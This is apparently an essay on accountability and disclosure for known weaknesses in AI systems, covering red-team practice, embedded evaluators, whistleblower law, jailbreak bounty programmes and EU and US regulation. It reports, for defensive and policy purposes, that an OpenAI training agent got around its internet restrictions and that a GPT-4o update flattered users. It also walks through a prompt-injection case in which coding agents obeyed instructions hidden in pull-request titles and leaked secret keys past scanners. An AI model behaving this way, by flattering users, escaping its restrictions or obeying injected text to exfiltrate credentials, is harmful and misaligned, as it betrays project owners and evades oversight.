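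Ownership without liability means that companies claim strong rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for it in the terms of service. They may also cite trade secrets to keep auditors out. Cooper and colleagues add that companies sometimes scapegoat the user, and cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A user who jailbreaks a system has usually broken the rules, so the company has some grounds for blaming them, but its own testers had already shown it what such a user could do. Blaming the user is hardly plausible for prompt injection, where the user is the victim.

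People often conflate responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. If a company asks only who would have to pay, it may never ask who should explain the decision.

The barriers to accountability depend partly on what a profession will tolerate. Cooper and colleagues note that many computer scientists came to expect developers to look for discrimination by algorithms and correct it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an unavoidable result of biased data.

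### What testers say about their employers

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with testers. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked at technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for independent testing firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had under a year's experience of red-teaming.

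Red-teaming often began late. The paper reports 11 cases where it began after developers had built the software and four where it began just before release. The paper gives no total, but these add up to 15, so they may cover everyone in the main round of interviews.

By that stage, a serious finding can mean expensive rework, and several testers met resistance. One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather-prediction system, fabricated disaster reports and paused its connected sensors. The reports amused the managers at first, and they thought of using them to promote the product on social media. Later the managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said that the flaw was in the system's architecture and that the defenders could not repair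 it.

The testers also tended to have little standing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A manager told one tester not to bother with attacks already documented online, because the engineers would have fixed them. But one published jailbreak worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An engineer at an online retailer said her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would probably pursue only the worst.

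The sample is small and young, and the researchers found some participants through others' contacts, so we can't tell from the study how common such pressure is in China, let alone at the largest American developers. But similar pressure seems likely in any company with a launch date, because a finding is harder to accept the later it arrives. OpenAI's testers experienced a milder version in April 2025, when the company launched an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, despite the testers' unease.

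Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red-teaming is only for show unless the organisation tracks each finding, ranks it by risk, acts on it and checks that the fix causes no new problems. They don't think a company has to address every risk its testers find. They would also start red-teaming before the system is built, while the company can still change the design cheaply, by asking what the system must never do and how an enemy might exploit it.

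### Owners, signatures and the power to stop a launch

The simplest remedy for the problem of many hands is to give every finding a named owner and a deadline. In the power-station example, the head of the classifier team might get four days to block the jailbreak. This fails if the owner, like the defenders of the weather system, lacks the authority or staff to make the repair. An owner under pressure can also meet the deadline by blocking only the reported wording, or have the finding downgraded to get a later deadline. It helps if the person who found the weakness decides when to close the finding.

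Some findings will still be unresolved at launch. In computer security, a senior officer often accepts such risks in writing. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive or a delegate does this for risks of severe harm. A signature makes it much harder to claim later that nobody made the decision. But an officer who signs fifty acceptances a month probably doesn't read them closely, and one who sees only a summary may not understand the risk. Lawyers may also discourage candid wording, because a plaintiff could obtain the document.

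Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, proposes a detailed record for boards reviewing an AI strategy, which would also suit a decision to accept a weakness found in testing. The board lists the assumptions behind the plan and grades the evidence for each as documented, tested, inferred, asserted, contradicted or unknown. It then records its decision and the events that would reopen the question. An officer who accepts a jailbreak on the assumption that the company would ban the attacker in time would have to record whether anyone had tested that assumption or merely asserted it. Janssen, who works at a consultancy, acknowledges that the method still needs testing in real organisations.

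The people who grade the evidence should not depend on the person whose launch is at stake. Janssen considers a review compromised if managers can narrow its scope after it starts, edit the findings before the board sees them, or refuse the reviewers access without the refusal appearing in the report. Managers may correct factual errors and reply separately. A red team outside the product group may hear about design changes late. But one of the testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed thought that working closely with the developers made red-teamers less creative, because they looked for faults where the developers' methods led them. Even a separate red team works for the same company, and its members may own shares in it.

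A red team's independence achieves little if the team can only advise. The evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets recommended against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The power to stop a system must also take effect quickly, and it did not when an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions in September 2026.

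A person with the power to halt a launch may also be reluctant to use it, especially after stopping an earlier one over a false alarm. A company can reduce this problem by requiring the head of safety to sign off before a launch can go ahead, so that doing nothing delays the release instead of allowing it. The head of safety will still face pressure to sign.

These measures work better if someone can later reconstruct what happened. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) proposes that companies audit their own AI systems throughout development. Auditors first define the system's purpose and possible harms, then map out who is working on it, collect documents, test the system and weigh the results against the company's stated principles. Each stage leaves a record, so a reader can trace a failure back to a decision and the people who made it. But the record contains only what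 people wrote down, and employees who expect outsiders to read their messages may settle awkward questions in conversation.

### Protection for staff who report outside

If the company ignores a finding, an employee may want to take it to a regulator. But traditional whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal conduct, and releasing a model with a known jailbreak may be legal. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

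California partly closed the gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act, starting in August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

| | California | European Union | US federal bill |
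|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, certain security lapses, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger |
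| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public | Federal authorities, Congress, or people inside the company |

California's act might not protect the red-teamer in the example. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a human hacker could fall outside the act, however serious the attack, unless the release also breached another part of it. A tester at an outside firm may have no protection either. The act is more useful for reports made inside the company, because it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel, give the person who reported monthly updates, and inform officers and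 directors at least quarterly.

The European rules protect more people and sometimes allow them to go public, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, but the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe somebody has broken the law. The federal bill would fit a known jailbreak best, because it would cover a failure to respond to a danger even where no law required a response. It would also stop employers from using contracts to waive the protection. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

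Legal protection usually takes effect after the employee has already been harmed. Someone who loses a job may wait years for compensation, and in a small industry other employers may remember the case. Even so, reducing what employees stand to lose by speaking up should help. In the volunteer's dilemma above, halving that loss would lower the chance that all ten employees stay silent from 17% to 8%.

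### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have been able to watch these decisions from inside. The main reason for placing them there, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, including how it responds to worrying behaviour, as on its model. An outsider who gets the finished model shortly before release can find a jailbreak but can't see what the company did about the previous one.

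Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive material. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Boero (2026) explained in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

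The right to publish turned out to have considerable limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared three weeks later. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. The assessment concerned the speed of AI research, where commercial secrecy matters a great deal. A report on jailbreaks might need fewer redactions for commercial reasons but more for safety, since publishing a working attack is dangerous.

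OpenAI announced agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

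OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism, though he welcomes the choice of assessors and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily.

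Under the terms that Apollo Research published and Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

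Under that last rule, a red-teamer could tell Apollo that a manager had removed a jailbreak from the launch summary, but Apollo could publish the allegation only with the documents or OpenAI's confirmation. The rule protects the company from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also makes an assessor a poor substitute for a whistleblower channel.

These assessors mostly study whether models misbehave on their own, not whether strangers can trick them. The arrangement closest to the power-station example is Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture, which includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic pays Accenture and has acknowledged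 that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that hopes to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient, even if it never consciously changes a finding.

Anthropic maintains that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. That seems right, since evaluators can ask questions and publish answers but can't impose consequences. In Bovens's terms, they supply information to a forum, such as a regulator or board, which still has to act on it.

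### Punishment and blame-free review

When a weakness the company knew about leads to harm, many people will want somebody to lose a job or go to court. Personal consequences have an advantage over fines, which shareholders pay and a rich company may treat as a cost of doing business. Britain has applied this reasoning to its banks since 2016. Each bank must assign its main responsibilities to named senior managers, and regulators can penalise a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Such a rule makes it much harder for managers to escape blame by saying that many people were involved.

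Safety engineers tend to be wary of punishment because frightened people stop reporting problems. In a study of eight hospital units published in 1996, Amy Edmondson found that the better-led units had higher recorded rates of medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to report mistakes. American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who report an inadvertent violation to a NASA-run system within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red-teaming to encourage "blameless transparency" about blind spots and bad assumptions.

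This concern applies strongly to red-teaming, because a good red team constantly finds problems. If every jailbreak damages an engineer's career, engineers will want fewer tests, and managers can easily reduce testing by starting it later.

Blaming one person can also leave the cause uncorrected. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses. A single programmer had written most of its software, but the manufacturer had removed hardware locks that protected patients on an earlier model, and had at first told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Punishing the programmer would not have fixed either decision. The American regulator responded by changing its reporting requirements for radiation equipment, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *therac 25*.

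Powerful people can use blame-free review to avoid responsibility. For example, an executive who ignores three warnings may describe the result as a lesson for the whole organisation. The reviews work best for people who made an honest mistake and reported it, and there is little reason to give the same protection to people who conceal a finding or punish somebody for raising it.

Two cases show what individual executives might have to answer for. In 2016, hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and had them sign agreements to keep quiet, while a federal agency was investigating Uber's security. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a crime. The conviction was for the cover-up, not for the weakness that let the hackers in. In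 2018, British regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Penalties like these should make people more willing to report problems.

In the power-station example, the red-teamer and the classifier engineers should be able to describe everything they missed without fear for their jobs. The product managers should have to explain why they chose fewer false alarms over a more sensitive classifier, though that choice may have been reasonable at the time. The chief executive should have to explain why they thought a one-page summary was enough. Anyone who deliberately left the jailbreak off that page deserves a penalty, even if no attacker ever used the jailbreak.

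## Who must be told about a known weakness

Many of the people who could limit the harm from a weakness work outside the company that built the system. For example, a hospital that uses a model to summarise letters could disconnect it from patient records for a week, but only if someone tells the hospital about the problem. Telling everyone everything would also help attackers, so a developer has to decide what each audience needs to know and when.

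### What each audience needs

Deployers need to know which versions and features the weakness affects, how often the attack works, and which permissions to remove until a repair is ready. Most do not need the text of the attack. A large bank might want the text so that it can test its own systems, and the developer can share it in confidence.

Users can do less with technical detail. If an agent has leaked someone's files, that person needs to know which files leaked and which passwords to change. Before any leak, a plain instruction not to let the agent open documents from strangers is more useful than an attack success rate.

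Other developers need the most detail, because a technique that works on one model often works on others, and they have to reproduce it before they can fix the weakness. They seem to get very little. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged for members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to share such information. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) recommends that the companies use this channel heavily and publish how much they use it.

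A government testing institute needs a working attack and enough access to try it. An official deciding whether to intervene needs to know how severe the weakness is and whether rival models share it. Anthropic cites this need as a reason for a common severity scale, which would let developers and governments describe jailbreaks in the same terms. Quartz (2026) reported that, after the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also promised selected government partners earlier access to some future models. Some laws also require reports to governments.

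The public needs enough information to judge how a company handles weaknesses in its AI systems, such as how many serious ones it has learned of and how long it took to fix them. The company can almost always provide this information without publishing a prompt that exploits a weakness.

### What to hold back, and for how long

A report of a jailbreak usually contains the attack and the dangerous answers it produced. The attack becomes less useful to criminals once the developer has blocked it, but an answer such as instructions for a chemical weapon stays dangerous. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, adopted a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* in August 2026 that allows it to withhold dangerous material altogether, especially if the material comes from a model with downloadable weights. The policy also allows Transluce to keep some attack texts to itself so that it can later check whether the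 developer fixed the broader problem or only blocked the published examples.

Secrecy protects people only until an attacker finds the same weakness. Suppose attackers would take 180 days on average to find a particular jailbreak, and are equally likely to find it on any day. The chance that they find it within t days is then

1 − e^(−t/180),

which is 28% for 60 days, 39% for 90 days and 87% for a year. A short period of secrecy is worthwhile if the developer uses it to make a repair. A long one mostly keeps the information from deployers, and the case for it is weaker still if the jailbreak combines techniques that anybody can find online.

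### What system cards disclose

Developers usually describe known weaknesses in a system card. The best cards include unflattering results. OpenAI's, for example, reported the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

In April 2026, the cards still differed much as they had in VentureBeat's comparison a few months earlier, according to the outlet's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Anthropic's 232-page card for Claude Opus 4.7 was again the most detailed. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 reported how well the model resisted injections, but not how well an agent built on it resisted them while using tools. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro was only a few pages long and mostly referred readers to an older card.

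FAR.AI has argued since 2025 that companies should report both what each model can do before they add safeguards and what it will do for an attacker afterwards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported only one of the two. Anthropic had published tests of versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but no results with the safeguards on. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 only with the safeguards on. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

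To show why both matter, they gave four models a chemistry test related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Score on the chemistry test | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
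| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

Someone who saw only how often each model complied with dangerous requests would think o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro about equally safe. But o1 had much more knowledge of chemistry, so a jailbreak of o1 would probably have been worse. The test scores alone wouldn't have distinguished o1 from GPT-4o, which complied with half of the dangerous requests.

The models are now obsolete, and the experiment was only an illustration. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used the chemistry test as a substitute. The argument still seems right, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card partly satisfied it by reporting hacking benchmark results with blocking on and off.

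One objection is that criminals can use a public ranking of models without safeguards to see which one is most worth breaking. The position paper *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen et al., 2025) proposes requiring companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies, and setting only a minimum standard for public disclosure.

A system card describes a model as it was on release day. If somebody finds a weakness three months later, deployers have little reason to reread the card, so the developer needs another way to tell them about it.

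### Reporting a weakness from outside

Outside researchers find many weaknesses after release, and they need a way to tell the developer. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that 36% of 264 companies selling AI products had no channel for reporting security flaws of any kind, and only 18% had policies that mentioned flaws specific to AI. Of the policies that did, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks.

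Barton-Cooper, who works at the research programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, described the largest developers' practices on 3 August 2026. Both have reported jailbreaks and write as frustrated participants. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

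OpenAI and Anthropic both paid for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's terms covered jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", and OpenAI's covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who found that the same jailbreak worked on another company's model couldn't be sure they were allowed to warn that company. The developers graded the reports themselves, using criteria the researchers couldn't see.

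Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 had much better terms. Anyone could submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement. They could also tell other affected developers, and could publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme paid nothing and covered no other subject or model.

Barton-Cooper's own experience with SpaceXAI was worse. The company's bounty programme directed people with concerns about its models to an email address. In October 2025 he sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply and had no way to find out whether anybody had read the report or acted on it.

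### The companies' side

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its security programme because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers people to use the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole group of related jailbreaks from a few examples. When they tried Google's buttons, they could flag a bad answer but had nowhere to explain the method that produced it. The programme does accept several kinds of prompt attack, so Google's objection is mainly to reports about what a model will write.

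Some secrecy is reasonable, because a researcher who publishes a working jailbreak before the developer fixes it may help somebody build a weapon, and a contract is one of the few ways to prevent this. But that doesn't justify silence about a jailbreak that the developer fixed a year ago. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements should keep the full prompts and harmful answers permanently confidential, let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period, and always allow them to warn governments and other affected developers. These terms would keep nearly all of the protection while making it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing finding, which may be why companies haven't offered them.

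Overly strict terms can also backfire. Some researchers already post their jailbreaks on social media because they won't sign such terms, and Anthropic has warned that people without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell jailbreaks to criminals.

In November, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical security flaws to $172,000, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It also plans a security sprint in which outside researchers will work with its AI, according to Ticong (2026) in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. Better pay should attract more skilled people, but it doesn't settle what they may publish or whom they may warn.

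From January 2027, Anthropic will give other companies 30 days to deal with serious flaws that Claude finds in their software, down from 90, according to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The policy doesn't apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. Jailbreaks can be harder to fix than ordinary software flaws, so a longer deadline might be justified for Anthropic's own models, but an unlimited one would be hard to justify.

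### How coordinated disclosure works

Software companies and security researchers had the same dispute decades ago, when companies wanted to keep flaws secret and researchers wanted to publish them. They gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the company limited time to fix it and then publishes.

If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can help. The best known is CERT/CC, which Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 1988. A researcher sends it a report, and its staff check the flaw and work out whose products it affects. They contact those companies privately and connect them with the researcher on a platform called VINCE. The companies prepare repairs, and CERT/CC publishes a public note explaining what to update. It can also assign the flaw an identifier in CVE, the public catalogue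 that companies' security scanners use to find vulnerable software.

Much of the pressure on a company comes from the deadline. CERT/CC's traditional default is to publish after 45 days even if no repair exists, though it can adjust the date, so a company can't keep a flaw secret forever by ignoring the report. Barton-Cooper couldn't put the same pressure on SpaceXAI, because publishing his jailbreak could have helped people make the weapon.

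Sinha and colleagues expect that disclosing AI flaws that can't be patched may require longer deadlines and involve more parties, especially for open models. Transluce gives developers 60 days' notice of serious weaknesses in public systems, including universal jailbreaks, and will agree to a longer period if the developer is making a genuine effort. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice of problems such as flattery, because attackers gain little from knowing about them and consumers may want to choose another product.

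### A clearinghouse for AI flaws

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar coordinator for jailbreaks. It would check who the researchers are, accept their reports year-round, and grade them by a published standard with help from outside experts. It would then warn every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, set a deadline for repairs, and help the researcher publish afterwards. The developers would jointly fund the researchers' rewards. The coordinator would also publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long the repairs took. No developer's system card currently lets readers compare models on these measures.

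Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, called for a Disclosure Coordination Center and legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Sinha and colleagues oppose creating separate centres for AI, because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Several of them work at the institute that runs CERT/CC, so they have some stake in the answer, but the coding-agent attacks described below support their argument, because those attacks combined a prompt injection with ordinary mistakes in handling passwords.

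FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released as a demonstration in July 2026, may make the dispute less important because it sends reports to existing organisations. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities, since merely possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the reporter fills in between six and about 30 fields, and the system suggests which developers, databases and coordinators should receive the report, though the reporter makes the final choice.

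Sending one report to several organisations through a shared system could save a lot of work. According to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, existing forms have from 7 to 53 fields, and notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At launch, however, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. The system can send reports to CERT/CC, and Carnegie Mellon University says its experts will review them and arrange disclosure where warranted.

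A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks would attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but a clearinghouse that grades reports and supervises fixes would have to store them. It would also need many skilled staff. At a forum in July, participants in the CVE Program (2026) said AI-assisted research was already increasing the number of reports and the work of checking them. An easier reporting form will bring in more reports, including more poor ones.

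### "Comment and control"

A 2026 case shows what can happen without a coordinator. Microsoft's GitHub hosts the code of millions of software projects. Outsiders can propose a change to a project's code by opening a pull request, which has a title and description. Many projects automatically run programs when someone opens a pull request, and some of those programs are AI agents. The agents often have access to the project's secret keys, which work like passwords.

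In October 2025 the security researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that he had hijacked one of these agents, Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed changes for security flaws. As Guan (2026) explains in *Comment And Control*, he put a malicious instruction in the title of a pull request. The tool copied the title into Claude's prompt, and Claude ran the commands and posted the results as a public comment. Anthropic asked whether the method could reach more sensitive data, and Guan showed that it could steal keys for Anthropic's service and GitHub.

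He and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University then tried the same idea on two other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own key after they added a fake section of "trusted content". GitHub's Copilot Agent was harder to exploit because GitHub had removed keys from the commands the agent ran, scanned its output for keys and restricted its network access. The researchers hid their instruction in text that is invisible on the web page. Copilot read the keys from another running process, encoded them so that the scanner missed them, and saved them to GitHub, which the network rules allowed.

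| Agent | Reward | The company's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical (9.4 out of 10), blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Accepted the report and credited the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan sent more evidence |

Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that when Guan published in mid-April 2026, none of the three companies had issued a public advisory or a CVE identifier. Guan knew that some users were still running a vulnerable version. A business that scanned its systems for known flaws would not have found this one, although Anthropic had rated it critical five months earlier. The companies could have told these users to update and to restrict the agent's permissions without publishing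 the attack. A coordinator could also have contacted other companies with similar agents, which Guan suspected were vulnerable too.

In June, Microsoft (2026) disclosed that its researchers had found a related way to expose secrets through the Claude Code GitHub Action, a different Anthropic tool from the one Guan first tested.

### Does a warning move responsibility to the deployer?

Anthropic's documentation for *Claude Code Security Reviewer* now warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and is suitable only for trusted pull requests. It recommends a setting that requires a person to approve each outside contribution before the agent runs.

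Anthropic gave this warning before Guan published the attack, but probably only after he had privately reported it to the company. Guan and Lyons both describe the change to the documentation as part of Anthropic's response to that report, and the Opus 4.7 system card came out months after it. However, VentureBeat reported that Anthropic had given the warning in a system card, and in its headline credited the card with predicting the attack. Tsiklauri, a security architect, also wrote that Anthropic had acknowledged the limitation in advance, in an article also called *Comment and Control*.

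There is a good argument that the warning nevertheless moves some responsibility to deployers. Anthropic can't know which keys a project gives the agent or who may propose changes. GitHub also withholds secrets by default when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of a project, so many projects were exposed only if somebody had changed that setting. A deployer who reads the warning, ignores it and lets strangers trigger the agent has taken a risk that Anthropic advised against. The warning is also fairly good. It appears directly below the set-up instructions, and the precaution in it would have worked here, because a person could have seen the malicious title. It would not have protected Copilot's users, who couldn't see the hidden instruction when they assigned the task.

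Tsiklauri wants deployers to read such warnings and assume that attackers will exploit every listed limitation. But he puts the burden of proof on the vendor. If an agent reads strangers' text, holds secret keys and can run commands, he would presume it vulnerable until the vendor publishes evidence that it isn't.

That seems fair, because the developer could have removed much of the danger itself. Claude didn't need to run arbitrary commands to review code, but the tool didn't limit which ones it could run. Anthropic's fix blocked the command Guan had used to list running processes, but he pointed out that another command would reveal the same keys. A short list of permitted commands would have been safer. A warning is mostly a disclaimer if the developer could have made the product safe by changing a default setting instead.

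It also matters whether people can follow the warning and still use the product for its main purpose. Anthropic launched its security review features in August 2025 to catch vulnerabilities before they reached production. A project most needs to check changes from strangers, so advice to use the tool only on trusted changes removes much of its value. The approval setting restores some of that value but takes up a maintainer's time.

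Anthropic tells users in its general documentation for Claude Code that they are responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them, and it also lists protections against prompt injection there. Making users responsible for review is reasonable when a programmer is at the keyboard, but it means little when an agent starts automatically and nobody is there to approve its commands.

A warning has to reach the people who rely on the product. Anthropic's example set-up always uses the latest version of the tool, but many careful teams keep their software at a version they have already checked, a common security precaution. Those teams would have missed the repair and had no reason to reread the documentation. Anthropic can fairly expect a new customer to read the page before installing the tool, but not somebody who installed it in September 2025, and still less that project's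 own users, whose data the stolen keys might unlock.

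## What the law requires before and after release

Warning deployers about a weakness doesn't exempt the developer or the deployers from any statute. As of December 2026, the main laws written with such weaknesses in mind are the European Union's AI Act and Cyber Resilience Act, and one act each from California and New York that covers the largest AI developers. The strictest rules on resistance to manipulation do not apply yet. Most of the rules already in force concern disasters, so they hardly affect a chatbot that leaks someone's address.

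| Law | Whom it covers | Start date | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Companies that sell or use AI for listed sensitive purposes or in regulated products | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: most capable general models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
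| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | National authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, chiefly those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same developers | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

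Under the European laws, the maximum fine is normally a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the AI Act, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates most systems according to their use. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as a lift. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the act's text with the changes made in July 2026.

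Article 9 requires the provider, usually the developer, to manage a high-risk system's risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. A jailbreak that its own testers have found would surely be foreseeable. The provider must then reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, add controls for those it can't eliminate, and inform deployers. It must also test the system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

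The act permits release with a known weakness if the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but it doesn't specify who judges this. For most Annex III uses, providers assess their own compliance, so they make the first judgement, though an authority may disagree later. Setting the thresholds in advance limits a provider's freedom. A provider that wrote down a maximum attack success rate of 1% can't easily decide after the test that 5% is fine, though it could have chosen 10% to begin with.

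Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying adequate technical information. These seem to include risks from a weakness with no known fix, although a provider might argue otherwise. The provider can nearly always warn deployers and can often restrict what the system can access.

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must be able to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does, what it produces or how well it works. This probably covers a member of the public who jailbreaks a system, since permission to use a chat window doesn't include permission to change the system's purpose. It is less clear whether it covers a deployer's own employee. The article mentions adversarial examples but sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires defences appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and the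 technical standards that should make this more precise are late.

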